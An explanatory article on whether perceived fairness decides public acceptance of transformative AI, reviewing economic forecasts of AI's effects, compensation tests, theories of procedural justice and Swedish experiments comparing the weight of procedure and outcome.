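# Perceived fairness and public acceptance of transformative AI

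## What does the claim that fairness decides public acceptance of AI say?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, however the machines work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) takes its definition from the grant-maker and writer Holden Karnofsky, who had in mind a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger, but much faster. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the editors of a recent volume on the economics of transformative AI, who add the condition that the machines surpass the most capable humans in several fields.

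One common view is that public acceptance of transformative AI depends on perceived fairness, meaning a person's own judgement that a decision, its process or its results are fair. The rival view is that people accept what makes them and their society richer, and resist what makes them poorer. The fairness view consists of several claims, some much easier to defend than others.

### Large gains, concentrated losses

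In July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a short statement, which the organisers presented in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and far faster, bringing large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards. One organiser, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, wanted "prosperity for the many, not just the few". In a scornful reply that appears in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution said he was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Cochrane's worry is about aggregate gains, the total benefit of a change regardless of who receives it, whereas Brynjolfsson's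 phrase is about how those gains are shared.

Most economists expect AI's economic effects to be milder than those of a new industrial revolution. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI professionals, proven forecasters and members of the public to predict the American economy out to 2050. The median respondent in every group expected growth of about 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecasts. Under a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist predicted 3.5% growth, the richest tenth of households holding 80% of all wealth by 2050, and a fall in labour force participation from about 62% to 55%. AI would account for roughly half of that fall, or some ten million jobs.

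According to a plain-language summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 in the rapid case than in the ordinary one. The economists gave the rapid case a 14% chance and were very unsure how much growth it would bring, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so the 14% estimate is old for this field.

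*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a transition in which total output rises throughout but some workers become poorer in absolute terms. The model has three kinds of worker. Some do tasks that AI can also do, such as translation, routine coding or customer service. Their wages fall with the price of AI as it improves, because employers can always buy AI instead. Others, such as machine learning engineers, build the AI. Their pay rises faster than the economy grows, because every other industry has to compete with the AI industry for them. Workers of the third kind, such as doctors and teachers, use AI without competing against it, and their pay keeps pace with total output.

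### A town of 100 people

Suppose a town of 100 people is considering a new machine that would give 90 of them 10 units each and take 50 units from each of the other 10. The gains would total 900 units and the losses 500, leaving the town as a whole 400 units better off. If everyone voted according to their own gain or loss, the town would approve the machine by 90 votes to 10.

It could still fail for reasons unrelated to fairness. Each loser has five times as much at stake as each winner, so the losers will probably turn up, organise and strike while most of the winners stay at home. American attitudes to trade show a similar pattern. Stantcheva (2024), in *Perceptions, Mindsets and Beliefs Shaping Policy Views*, reports that only 20 to 30% of respondents felt that trade threatened their jobs, but that this feeling was pivotal for their views. People changed their opinions on trade policy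 when prompted to think about threats to jobs, but not when prompted to think about their gains as consumers.

The town may also not know in advance who the ten losers will be. If everyone has a one in ten chance of losing 50 and a nine in ten chance of gaining 10, the average result is a gain of 4, but a cautious person with a mortgage might well refuse the gamble. Many workers are in roughly this position with AI, since current models give widely different forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable, as *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows.

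Fairness is at issue when people object to something other than their own loss. Some of the 90 may think it wrong to take 10 units each if that ruins ten neighbours. Some of the ten might have accepted the loss if they had been asked first. Raising total income further would not answer either objection. When a public rejects a change that would have raised total income, the rejection alone is weak evidence that fairness was the reason, because people may have been objecting only to their own losses.

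### The test economists use, and the word "could"

By one criterion economists use, the machine is an improvement even if the ten get nothing. Feldman explains the criterion's origin in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*. Most twentieth-century economists had given up comparing one person's happiness with another's, and nearly every real policy has winners and losers, so they needed another way to judge whether one situation was better than another. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

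In the town, the 90 could repay the ten's losses exactly by handing over about 5.6 units each. If each handed over 6, the ten would share 540 units, and everyone in town would end up 4 units better off.

| What the winners pay | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Town total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +10 | −50 | +400 |
| Enough to repay the losses | +4.4 | 0 | +400 |
| Enough to share the gain equally | +4 | +4 | +400 |

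All three rows pass the test, because the test requires only that the payment be possible. The bottom two rows are what economists call Pareto improvements, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. The top row is only a potential Pareto improvement. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. Kaldor wrote that whether the landowners should actually be compensated was a political question on which an economist, as an economist, could hardly give an opinion.

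The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen thought that this took away the test's moral force. In *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sen (2000) points out that if the winners do compensate the losers, anyone can judge the final result directly and the test adds nothing. If they don't, it is hard to see why the losers should count the change as a social improvement. Compensation tests are therefore "either redundant or unconvincing". A defender can reply that over a long run of such decisions the losers of one will be winners in the next, so everybody gains in the end. That reply looks weak for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, because a translator who loses a career at fifty may not live to benefit from the next one.

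The test also has a logical fault, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. When a change brings more of one good and less of another, the test can approve the change and then approve reversing it. The town avoids this because its gains and losses are all in one unit, which isn't true of a real economy.

In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok calculates whether the winners from AI could afford to compensate workers. Workers' total income is GDP multiplied by labour's share of it. Suppose that without AI, growth is 2% a year and labour gets 60% of GDP. If AI lifts growth to 10%, GDP after ten years is more than twice what it would have been, so a labour share of about 28% would give workers the same total income. In Tabarrok's most extreme scenario labour gets only 22.9%, and closing the gap takes a transfer of 5.3% of GDP. In the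 pessimistic scenario, where AI displaces few tasks and growth barely moves, the transfer is 2.7%. These are manageable sums, but as Tabarrok acknowledges, they only maintain workers' combined income. An engineer's raise can cancel out a clerk's lost wage in that total, just as the 90 cancel out the ten in the town's 400.

Jackson and Kanik model the groups separately and also find that taxes and transfers could leave every group better off. The size of the tax depends on what the public thinks the losers are owed. If the aim is to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax on the workers who build AI first rises and then falls, because the builders eventually earn so much that a small share of their pay is enough. If the aim is for everyone to gain in the same proportion, the tax has to keep rising. The model assumes that everyone works the same hours whatever the tax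 rate, so taxes on labour do no economic damage and compensation looks cheaper than it would be.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 71.8% of economists favoured a programme to retrain workers in jobs at high risk of automation, but they put the chance that it would happen at 10%.

### Outcomes, shares and procedures

Suppose now that the town council approves the machine, and think of one resident, a translator, who is among the ten.

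Outcome favourability is how far a decision matches what a person wanted. It is low for the translator, because she opposed the machine and the council approved it. Distributive fairness is the fairness of who gains and who loses. She may think it unfair that ten people bear all the losses, or she may think that the ten are young and will cope. Procedural fairness is the fairness of how the council decided, including whether it was unbiased and whether it gave the people affected a chance to state their views beforehand, which is called voice. She can hold any combination of these judgements, and might consider the split reasonable but still be furious that nobody asked her.

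The research is easy to misread because people can want an outcome for unselfish reasons. One of the 90 may have opposed the machine purely for the translator's sake. When the council approves it, the outcome is unfavourable to that person too, because they think it is distributively unfair. So an experiment in which outcome favourability has a far larger effect than any other factor shows that people care about results, but not that they care only about their own.

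People also respond to these judgements in different ways. An opinion is a view that someone will give to a pollster, and holding it requires no sacrifice. Decision acceptance is willingness to go along with a decision, including one that the person disagrees with. Backlash is action against the change, such as votes, strikes, protest or sabotage. Many people comply with decisions they dislike, and a few angry, well-organised people can stop something that most of their neighbours mildly favour. Even opinions about AI are unsettled. Many people fear for their own jobs while a majority seems optimistic about the technology overall, and the answers change with the wording of the question. Perceived legitimacy, the belief that an authority has the right to decide, is different from all three, and from whether the authority really has that right.

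### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that fairness decides whether people accept AI might mean any of these:

- The procedure-first claim: the way a decision comes about weighs more with people than whether they get the result they wanted.
- The broad claim: judgements of fairness, about both process and distribution, predict acceptance better than the size of the total gain does.
- The modest claim: among people who did not get what they wanted, a fair procedure wins some additional acceptance.

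Testing the procedure-first claim requires an experiment that varies the process and the result separately. Researchers might tell some people that the council held hearings and others that it did not, then within each group give half the decision they wanted and half the opposite. The claim holds up if hearings affect acceptance more than getting the preferred decision does, and it is false if repeated studies find the reverse. Asking people how fair the process seemed is a poor substitute, because people who don't get the decision they wanted tend to rate the process as less fair.

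The broad claim is harder to test, since it includes distributive fairness, which is a judgement about outcomes. It would gain support if people who expect the same total gain accepted or opposed AI according to whether they thought the shares were fair, or if people chose a smaller gain with compensation over a larger one without it. It would lose support if acceptance could be predicted mostly from beliefs about the total gain, with fairness adding little. Stantcheva's American surveys give mixed evidence. On taxes, fairness concerns are the best predictor of which policies people support. On trade, the best predictor of support for openness is the belief that trade makes the economy more efficient, which is a belief about total gains. But people who think the government can help the losers by other means do not oppose free trade, even when they are sure that it will hurt some groups. They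 ask for more redistribution instead. This resembles the compensation test, except that it requires that the losers will be compensated, not just that they could be.

If the modest claim is true, losers who had a fair hearing should be more willing to go along with the decision than losers who had none. Large studies that found no difference between the two groups would be strong evidence against the claim. A small study that finds no difference is only weak evidence, because it could easily miss an effect of the size in question. The modest claim can be true while the procedure-first claim is false, but people often quote evidence for the first as if it established the second. A government should also care how large the effect is. Hearings that make the ten slightly less angry might be worth holding and still do less than repaying them part of the 50.

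None of this applies easily to the past, because we can't repeat the events of 1811 with workers consulted first. For machine-breaking and strikes, the evidence has to come from what the protesters demanded and from whether similar machines met less resistance where workers had a say or a share of the proceeds. Places where employers bargained probably also differed in other ways, so these comparisons can suggest a cause but not prove it.

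### Reading the numbers

A correlation measures how closely two things move together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one that goes along with variation in the other, so if perceived fairness and acceptance have a correlation of 0.5, they share a quarter of their variation. The correlation does not show which causes which, since people may accept a decision because it seemed fair or call it fair because they liked it. The same share can be calculated for several predictors together. In a survey of 20 countries that Stantcheva describes, people's social and economic characteristics together accounted for only 9% of the variation in their views on climate policy.

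A regression coefficient is the difference in the outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in one factor, among people who are alike on the other factors in the regression. If acceptance runs from 1 to 7 and the coefficient on "had a hearing" is 0.8, people who had a hearing score 0.8 points higher on average than otherwise similar people who did not. This difference is a causal effect if researchers assigned the hearings at random. Otherwise, an unmeasured difference between the groups may be producing it. Two coefficients can be compared only if their factors are on comparable scales, and a unit of income is not comparable to a unit of fairness.

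A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment that randomly varies several features of an option to measure the effect of each. Respondents might choose between pairs of AI policies that differ in growth, in who pays and in whether workers had a say. The effect of a feature is the average change in the chance that people pick an option, in percentage points, when that feature takes one value instead of another. An effect of 8 points for consulting workers could mean that people pick policies with consultation 54% of the time and policies without it 46% of the time. The size of an effect depends on the values the researchers chose to compare. Growth will look unimportant if the options are 1% and 2%, and very important if they are 1% and 10%, so a finding that fairness matters more than growth holds only for the amounts of each that were compared. Picking a policy in a questionnaire also only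 expresses an opinion, which is different from accepting a real decision and even more different from going on strike against one.

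## Why might a fair process lead people to accept a decision they dislike?

A hearing would not return any of the 50 units the translator loses to the machine, but it might still make her more willing to accept the decision. Psychologists and economists have four main explanations for why, which differ on when a hearing should help. It might help only if it could have changed the decision, mainly if she feels that she belongs to the town, or mainly if she doesn't yet know whether to trust the council. Or she might value being asked regardless of the outcome.

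### What counts as a fair process

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six features that people look for in a fair procedure. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) lists them with some later additions. The AI examples below are invented.

| Leventhal's criterion | What it requires | An AI-related instance |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rules apply to everyone | A firm that asks whether AI could do each job asks it about managers as well as clerks |
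| No self-interest | The decider has no personal stake | The consultant who recommends an AI system earns no commission on it |
| Accuracy | The decision rests on good information | A hospital checks an AI system's error rate on its own patients before cutting staff |
| Correctability | People can get mistakes put right | A job applicant whom an AI tool rejected can ask a person to look again |
| Representation | The process takes in the interests of everyone affected | Agency and night-shift workers have members on the automation committee |
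| Ethics | The process follows ordinary moral standards | An employer does not secretly record staff to train their replacement |

Giving people a voice helps with several of these at once, since they can supply missing facts and point out mistakes. Later researchers added whether those in charge explain their reasons and treat people with respect. A firm could meet every criterion in the table and still fail to do this, for example by announcing the layoffs in an unsigned email.

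### Control over the result

The oldest of the four explanations comes from John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's 1975 work on legal disputes. They distinguished decision control, a say in the verdict, from process control, the chance to present one's case when someone else decides the verdict. As Colquitt recounts in *Organizational Justice* (2012), disputants thought a procedure was fair when they had process control because they could use it to try to influence the result.

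One explanation assumes that people want good results for themselves. Being heard improves their chances, and even those who lose this time can expect a fair process to produce better results later. Brockner and Wiesenfeld apply this explanation to a year-long pay freeze at a manufacturing plant. Half of the employees in the study attended workshops where they learned that managers had considered their concerns and applied the freeze impartially. Employees who suffered more hardship from the freeze trusted the company less, but only if they had not attended the workshops. Those who attended may have believed that the company would make it up to them.

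This reasoning fits a pay freeze better than a layoff, because a worker replaced by a machine won't face later decisions by that employer. Yet process seems to matter to laid-off workers too. Brockner and Wiesenfeld review another study, which covered 218 laid-off workers queuing to apply for unemployment benefits. Advance notice made more difference to their views on whether the government should regulate layoffs when they thought their severance terms were ungenerous. But notice also gives people time to look for work, so it is partly a material benefit and not a clean measure of process.

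In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value voice only because it gives them control over the decision. They gave students a task and set a goal for how much work each had to complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and the rest had no say.

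The students with early voice rated the procedure fairest, followed by those with late voice and then those with no voice. Feelings of control accounted for part of the benefit of voice but not all of it. Influence evidently matters, since early voice was rated fairer than late voice, but it can't explain why late voice was rated fairer than no voice. However, the stakes were only a short spell of work in a laboratory, and a hearing after the decision may not do as much for someone losing a career.

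### Standing in the group

In 1988, Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler proposed the group-value theory, which holds that people care about process because they read it as a sign of their place in the group. People draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, and an authority represents the group. If the council listens to the translator politely and without bias, she can conclude that the town still regards her as a full member, which gives her less reason to fight the decision. According to Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), people use their judgements of procedural fairness to gauge their relationship with an authority and the group it represents. On this view, late voice can help because being heard shows respect even when it cannot change the decision.

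The theory predicts that process matters most to people who identify with the group the authority represents. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) tested this in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns* among members of four ethnically based unions at a public-sector organisation. They asked each person about a conflict with a supervisor, and analysed the 221 cases in which the supervisor came from a different ethnic background.

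Among employees who identified strongly with the organisation, the supervisor's honesty, good intentions and politeness predicted acceptance of the decision with a coefficient of 0.54, against 0.26 for how favourable the outcome was. Among weak identifiers the order flipped, with 0.32 for treatment and 0.42 for outcome. (These coefficients are on a common scale, so it is reasonable to compare them.)

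This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The difference in the weight of the outcome was statistically significant, but the difference in the weight of treatment, which is closest to the theory, could have been due to chance. Only 29% of the employees returned the questionnaire. The same people rated the treatment, the outcome and their own acceptance, so anger about one may have affected their ratings of the others. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled who felt part of a group. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2004), in *Group belongingness and procedural justice*, found that voice made more difference to people whose peers had included them than to those who had been left out.

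If group-value theory is right, a hearing held by people's own union or town council should do more to make them accept a decision than an identical hearing held by a foreign AI company, because they care more about what their own group thinks of them. But the same difference could arise because people expect an outsider to be biased.

Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, tested this explanation. They asked 128 students to imagine competing for a promotion against someone from another department, whose manager would make the choice. Some students read that this manager often favoured the manager's own staff, and others that this never happened. The manager then let either both candidates or neither argue their case, and gave the job to one of them. Being allowed to argue their case made students more willing to accept the decision when the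 manager had a reputation for impartiality, but not when the manager had a reputation for bias. A second experiment found the same pattern for intentions to protest. So an outsider can gain acceptance by listening if people already believe the outsider will be impartial.

### A shortcut for judging those in charge

A third explanation, called fairness heuristic theory, is that people use the fairness of a process as a shortcut for deciding whether to trust an authority. Letting an authority decide is risky because it might abuse its power. Most people have little direct evidence about whether it will, but they can usually see how it makes decisions. If the process looks fair, they accept the result without working out whether it is good. *When fairness works* (Lind and Van den Bos, 2002) broadened the theory into an account of how people cope with uncertainty in general.

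The uncertainty explanation is distinctive in predicting that process will matter most when people don't know whether they can trust the authority. *When do we need procedural fairness?* (Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind, 1998) found that voice affected judgements of fairness most when it was unclear whether the authority was trustworthy, and less when the authority was clearly trustworthy or clearly not. In three later experiments, reported in Van den Bos's *Uncertainty management* (2001), participants who first answered two questions about what it is like to feel uncertain reacted more strongly to how fairly they were treated than those who had not. This is hard to explain by control, because thinking about uncertainty gave nobody more influence.

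The order in which people learn things also matters, as a shortcut theory would predict. In Dutch experiments that Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, students learned how accurate a selection or grading procedure was either before or after they learned whether they had succeeded. Whichever information came first had the larger effect. Learning about the procedure second made no difference to students who had succeeded.

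Ståhl's result doesn't fit this theory neatly. People should already know what to expect from a manager who never plays favourites, so voice should have made little difference, yet that was the condition in which it worked. Perhaps second-hand gossip about a manager still leaves people with plenty of doubt. Or voice may matter most when people are unsure about a manager, and not at all once they suspect bias.

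The authority's power may matter too. Van Dijke, De Cremer and Mayer argue in *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects* (2010) that unfair procedures reduce trust more when the authority has a lot of power over people. This would make sense if people use procedures to judge the risk that the authority will abuse its power. Together, these predictions suggest that the fairness of the process should strongly affect whether people accept decisions about transformative AI, at least at first, because the deciders would be powerful and many of the people affected would know little about them.

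### Valuing the process for its own sake

The economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer think people get satisfaction or displeasure from how things are decided, separately from what is decided. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) traces this to three psychological needs: to direct one's own actions, to belong and to feel competent. The need to belong overlaps with group-value theory, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The clearest difference is that this one also applies to people who get the decision they wanted. Frey and colleagues give the example of university staff who resent not having been consulted about a decision they entirely agree with.

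An economist could object that being consulted is just another outcome people like. Frey and colleagues accept that outcomes can be defined this broadly, but point out that in practice economists usually model things like income. Their own examples don't always separate procedure from outcome, though. They cite a survey in which 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, and read this as a reaction to the procedure. But a higher price also leaves customers with less money, so the complaint may be about who gains and who loses.

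Two findings fit the theory better. Frey and Stutzer, in *Beyond Bentham*, found that the right to participate in politics gave people a stronger feeling of self-determination and influence than actually participating did. In the economic experiment in *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, subordinates who could state their opinion before a decision were kinder to the decision-maker afterwards, whatever the decision was.

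But a person can feel better about a decision and still reject it. If the translator values a hearing at 3 units and the machine leaves her 50 units worse off, she still loses 47 overall, and on this theory alone the hearing would change her mind only if she was already close to accepting. Frey and colleagues describe American litigants who could either accept a court-ordered arbitration award or reject it and go to trial. Their choice depended much more on how fair they thought the arbitration was than on how good the award was. They were making a real decision with money at stake, but fairness wasn't assigned at random, and litigants who liked the award may have thought the hearing fairer for that reason.

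### How process and outcome combine

The four explanations concern why process matters. A separate question is whether it matters equally to winners and losers, which researchers express with a formula:

acceptance = a + b × outcome + c × process + d × outcome × process

Here outcome is 1 if the person got the decision they wanted and 0 otherwise, and process is 1 if it was fair and 0 otherwise. So a is the acceptance of someone who lost in an unfair process, b is what winning adds when the process is unfair, and c is what a fair process adds for someone who lost. The last term applies only when outcome and process are both 1, and d is how much the effect of one changes when the other is 1. For an invented example on a scale from 1 to 7, let a = 2, b = 3, c = 2 and d = −1.5.

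| | Unfair process | Fair process | Gain from fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted decision | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 |
| Wanted decision | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain from winning | 3 | 1.5 | |

Because d is negative, a fair process raises acceptance more for losers than for winners, by four times as much in this example. Winning also matters less when the process is fair. But the outcome still matters more than fairness here, since someone who lost fairly is less accepting, at 4, than someone who won unfairly, at 5. A negative d therefore supports the modest claim but not the procedure-first claim.

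Three of the explanations give a reason to expect a negative d. Under the control theory, losers who had a fair process expect to do better next time, so this loss matters less to them. Under group-value theory, people whom the authority treats badly come to see the relationship as only a transaction and focus on what they get out of it. Under the shortcut theory, a bad result makes people ask what went wrong, so they examine the process, while winners have little reason to. In its simplest form, Frey's theory gives no such reason, because if people just add the pleasure of a good process to the value of the result, d is zero.

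Robert Folger, a psychologist who studied resentment at work, proposed a more direct explanation, called referent cognitions theory. In this theory, people feel resentful when they can easily imagine a better result and the process did not justify the one they got. Either a fair process or a good result is therefore enough to prevent most of the resentment. In an experiment that Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, Jerald Greenberg paid students either fairly or too little for clerical work, and varied how well the experimenter justified the pay and how considerately the experimenter treated them. Students stole the most money when low pay came with a poor process, and theft resembles backlash much more than a questionnaire rating does.

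Brockner and Wiesenfeld found this negative interaction to be the most common pattern across 45 independent samples, covering layoffs, drug testing, smoking bans, court cases and laboratory tasks. They also considered whether the upper limit of the measuring scale could produce it. In one simulated trial, participants who won after an unfair procedure scored 8.83 out of 9 on one measure, so a fair procedure could hardly have raised their score, while losers scored 1.45 and had much more room to rise. That would make d negative even if fairness mattered equally to both groups. But on another measure in the same study, the winners scored only 5.25 and the interaction still appeared.

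The review is less useful for judging how large d is. Brockner and Wiesenfeld tabulated the studies that found an interaction, and mentioned in a footnote several that found none or the reverse. They did not calculate an average effect because the studies measured such different reactions. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) found no interaction in its Swedish experiments on policy decisions.

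Trust may explain some of the disagreement. In five studies of employees, Brockner, Bianchi and Van den Bos found the usual pattern when employees trusted management. When trust was low, employees instead responded especially well to a fair process and a good outcome together. Three further studies by Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos found the same reversal. In the formula, distrust could mean, for example, a = 2, b = 1, c = 0.5 and d = +1.5. A fair process then moves the losers only from 2 to 2.5, but the winners from 3 to 5. If a distrustful public reacts to AI this way, a fair process will mostly please people who got the outcome they wanted.

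Brockner and Wiesenfeld suggest that group-value theory will work less well for people whose basic economic needs are unmet, as may happen after a job loss, because they have more reason to care about the money. They also note that a fair process makes results matter less for acceptance but more for self-esteem. One likely reason is that people who lose unfairly can blame the process. A worker who loses a job after a fair comparison with an AI system may accept the decision more readily than after an unfair one, but feel worse about themselves.

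### Voice that changes nothing

Asking people for their views can also leave them angrier than if nobody had asked. Psychologists call this the frustration effect and trace it to Folger's *Distributive and procedural justice* (1977), an experiment on how the effect of having a voice depends on whether an unfair situation improves. Someone who complains about low pay and then gets a rise has reason to think well of the procedure, but someone who complains repeatedly without getting one has had their hopes raised and then disappointed.

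If the translator speaks at the hearing and the council then reads out an approval it had plainly written the day before, she has a reason to be angrier under each theory. She had no influence, the council did not respect her enough to listen, and it was willing to pretend otherwise. In the formula, c would be negative for a sham hearing like this.

This seems to contradict the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, in which voice helped even when it came too late to change the goal. The difference may be that nobody led the students with late voice to believe they could change it, so they had no hope to lose and could see the experimenter's interest as courtesy. This is only a plausible reading, because the experiment did not compare honest late voice with a sham hearing.

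The evidence that letting people speak and then ignoring them does harm is also weaker than the evidence that it has no effect. Ståhl and colleagues cite earlier research in which a chance to speak had no positive effect on people who doubted that the authority was considering their views. They also cite an experiment by David De Cremer in which people who expected bias were equally negative whether or not the authority used accurate procedures. Neither procedure made things worse, which is one reason sham consultation can tempt an authority that wants compliance and has already made up its mind.

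## How much does process count beside getting the outcome one wanted?

A hearing might make the translator more willing to accept the machine, but the council would want to know how that effect compares with giving her the decision she wanted. Most research on procedural fairness cannot be used to make that comparison. In 2009 Esaiasson and colleagues reviewed 500 journal articles in the field. Researchers had varied the procedure themselves in only 52, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. The remaining 448 relied on how fair a process had seemed to people, which depends partly on whether they won. Esaiasson's group later ran 28 experiments of its own.

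### A ban on religious symbols

In the first experiment, travellers at Gothenburg's central station read about a proposal to ban religious symbols such as veils and crucifixes from their local schools, and said whether they supported it. They then read that either experts at the local school agency or voters in a referendum had made the decision, and that the result was either a ban or no ban. The researchers chose the decision-maker and the result at random. The 312 participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

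The researchers rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1 and estimated two linked equations, which together make up a path model. Without the constants, they are:

fairness = 0.285 × referendum + 0.196 × wanted outcome

acceptance = 0.378 × fairness + 0.323 × wanted outcome − 0.011 × referendum

In these equations, "referendum" is 1 if the voters decided and 0 if the experts did, "wanted outcome" is 1 for people who got the decision they preferred, and "fairness" is the participant's own rating of the process. A referendum raises the fairness rating by 0.285, and each unit of fairness goes with 0.378 more acceptance, so the referendum's indirect effect on acceptance is 0.285 × 0.378, or about 0.108. Adding its direct effect of −0.011 gives a total of 0.097. Getting the wanted outcome has an indirect effect through fairness of 0.196 × 0.378, or 0.074, and a direct effect of 0.323. The total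 is 0.397, about four times the effect of the referendum.

On the original seven-point scale, deciding by referendum rather than by experts raised acceptance by about 0.6 points, and a favourable decision raised it by about 2.4. Someone who lost a referendum would therefore be about 1.8 points less accepting than someone who got the decision they wanted from experts.

The two totals are trustworthy because the researchers assigned the procedure and the decision at random. The 0.378 is less reliable because participants rated the fairness of the process and their own acceptance almost at the same time, so either answer may have influenced the other. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed fairness influenced acceptance and not the reverse, which is the assumption most favorable to the theory they were testing.

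### School classes, teachers and a national sample

Most of the later experiments followed the same plan with teachers, political science students or high school pupils. In nine of the comparisons, the researchers gave school classes real money, an average of $290 each, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. Each class discussed the choice for about twenty minutes, then used a decision procedure that the researchers had picked at random, such as a vote of the whole class, elected representatives or outside experts.

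The table shows simple averages of the estimated total effects on acceptance in the 27 main experiments, ignoring differences in sample size.

| What the researchers compared | Experiments | Effect of procedure | Effect of wanted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct vote instead of experts | 8 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Direct vote instead of elected representatives | 7 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Two versions of one procedure, such as a vote with or without discussion | 12 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
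| All | 27 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The effect of procedure ranged from −0.04 to 0.18 and was statistically significant in seven of the 27 experiments. The effect of getting the wanted outcome ranged from 0.11 to 0.53 and was significant in all 27. On average, the outcome effect was more than seven times as strong. Esaiasson and colleagues describe it as consistently about twice as strong, but that is true only of the experiments where procedure had its largest effects.

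The experiment closest to the translator's hearing varied whether pupils could speak before an expert decided what to do with the money. Being able to speak raised their fairness ratings by 0.17 but their acceptance by only 0.015. With 118 pupils, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.10, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. In another experiment, pupils rated a vote on whether teachers could confiscate phones as much fairer than an expert decision, by 0.28, but were barely more willing to accept the result. In the classes with real money, procedure had its largest effect where the unfairness was most obvious. In some classes, the experimenters sided with the option that had lost the vote and made the pupils vote again, and acceptance was 0.135 lower than after an honest vote.

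The 27 experiments come from twelve rounds of data collection, and some of the same people count in more than one comparison, so the results are not independent confirmations. Because most participants were between 16 and 19, the researchers ran a 28th experiment on 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited national panel. It asked whether municipalities should ban begging, then a heated issue in Sweden. A referendum made people 0.02 more accepting than a council decision, with a margin of error from about −0.01 to 0.06. Getting the preferred decision made them 0.42 more accepting. A sample this large is very unlikely to have missed a big benefit from the referendum.

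The comparison is lopsided because winning and losing are the two ends of the range of outcomes, whereas a referendum, an elected council and an expert agency are all respectable ways to decide something. Bribery or a secret decree would presumably do more damage to acceptance. The group's conclusion is therefore limited to authorities that already behave decently, which have little to gain in acceptance by improving their procedures further.

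The results are strong evidence against the claim that procedure matters more than outcome in decisions of this kind. They don't show that people lack concern for others, because a pupil who wanted to give the money away also lost when the class kept it.

### Why losers call the process unfair

In the station experiment, people who got the decision they wanted rated the process 0.196 fairer than those who didn't, although both groups had read about the same procedures. The gap was larger in the begging experiment, where getting the decision they wanted raised people's fairness ratings by 0.26, about twice as much as holding a referendum did. The same bias appeared in 25 of the 27 main experiments.

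For this reason, research on perceived fairness can exaggerate the effect of a fair procedure. Suppose the council holds one hearing, and everyone in the town agrees on what happened there. The 50 people who get the decision they wanted call the hearing fair and accept the result, while the other 50 call it unfair and reject the result. Perceived fairness and acceptance have a correlation of 1, but there was only one hearing, so differences in procedure cannot have caused the correlation. Real cases are less extreme, but part of any such correlation arises in the same way.

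The most recent pooled estimate comes from Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova (2024), *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system*, which combined 69 samples with 50,814 respondents. They found an average correlation of 0.43 between how fairly people think political authorities act and their attitudes to those authorities and their decisions, so the two share about 18% of their variation. The correlation was 0.40 for attitudes to specific rules and decisions, and 0.51 for attitudes to institutions or the political system as a whole. Every study in the analysis measured fairness by asking people about it, and the analysis excluded experiments that varied the procedure without asking participants how fair it was. The 0.40 therefore overstates the likely benefit of better hearings.

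A pooled estimate from experiments that varied the procedure would be more useful. In *Determinants of Citizens' Acceptance of Salient Policy Decisions*, Remcho is combining research on when people accept policies, after a search of more than 20,000 articles. But the influences under study are people's personal characteristics, how much the decision affects them and political polarisation, not procedure.

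In the station experiment, the coefficient on perceived fairness (0.378) is larger than the direct effect of the wanted outcome (0.323), but this does not mean that fairness matters more. The 0.378 is the difference between people who think the process was as unfair as possible and people who think it was as fair as possible. An authority can choose a procedure but not how fair its citizens will think it is, and replacing experts with a referendum moved perceived fairness less than a third of the way along the scale.

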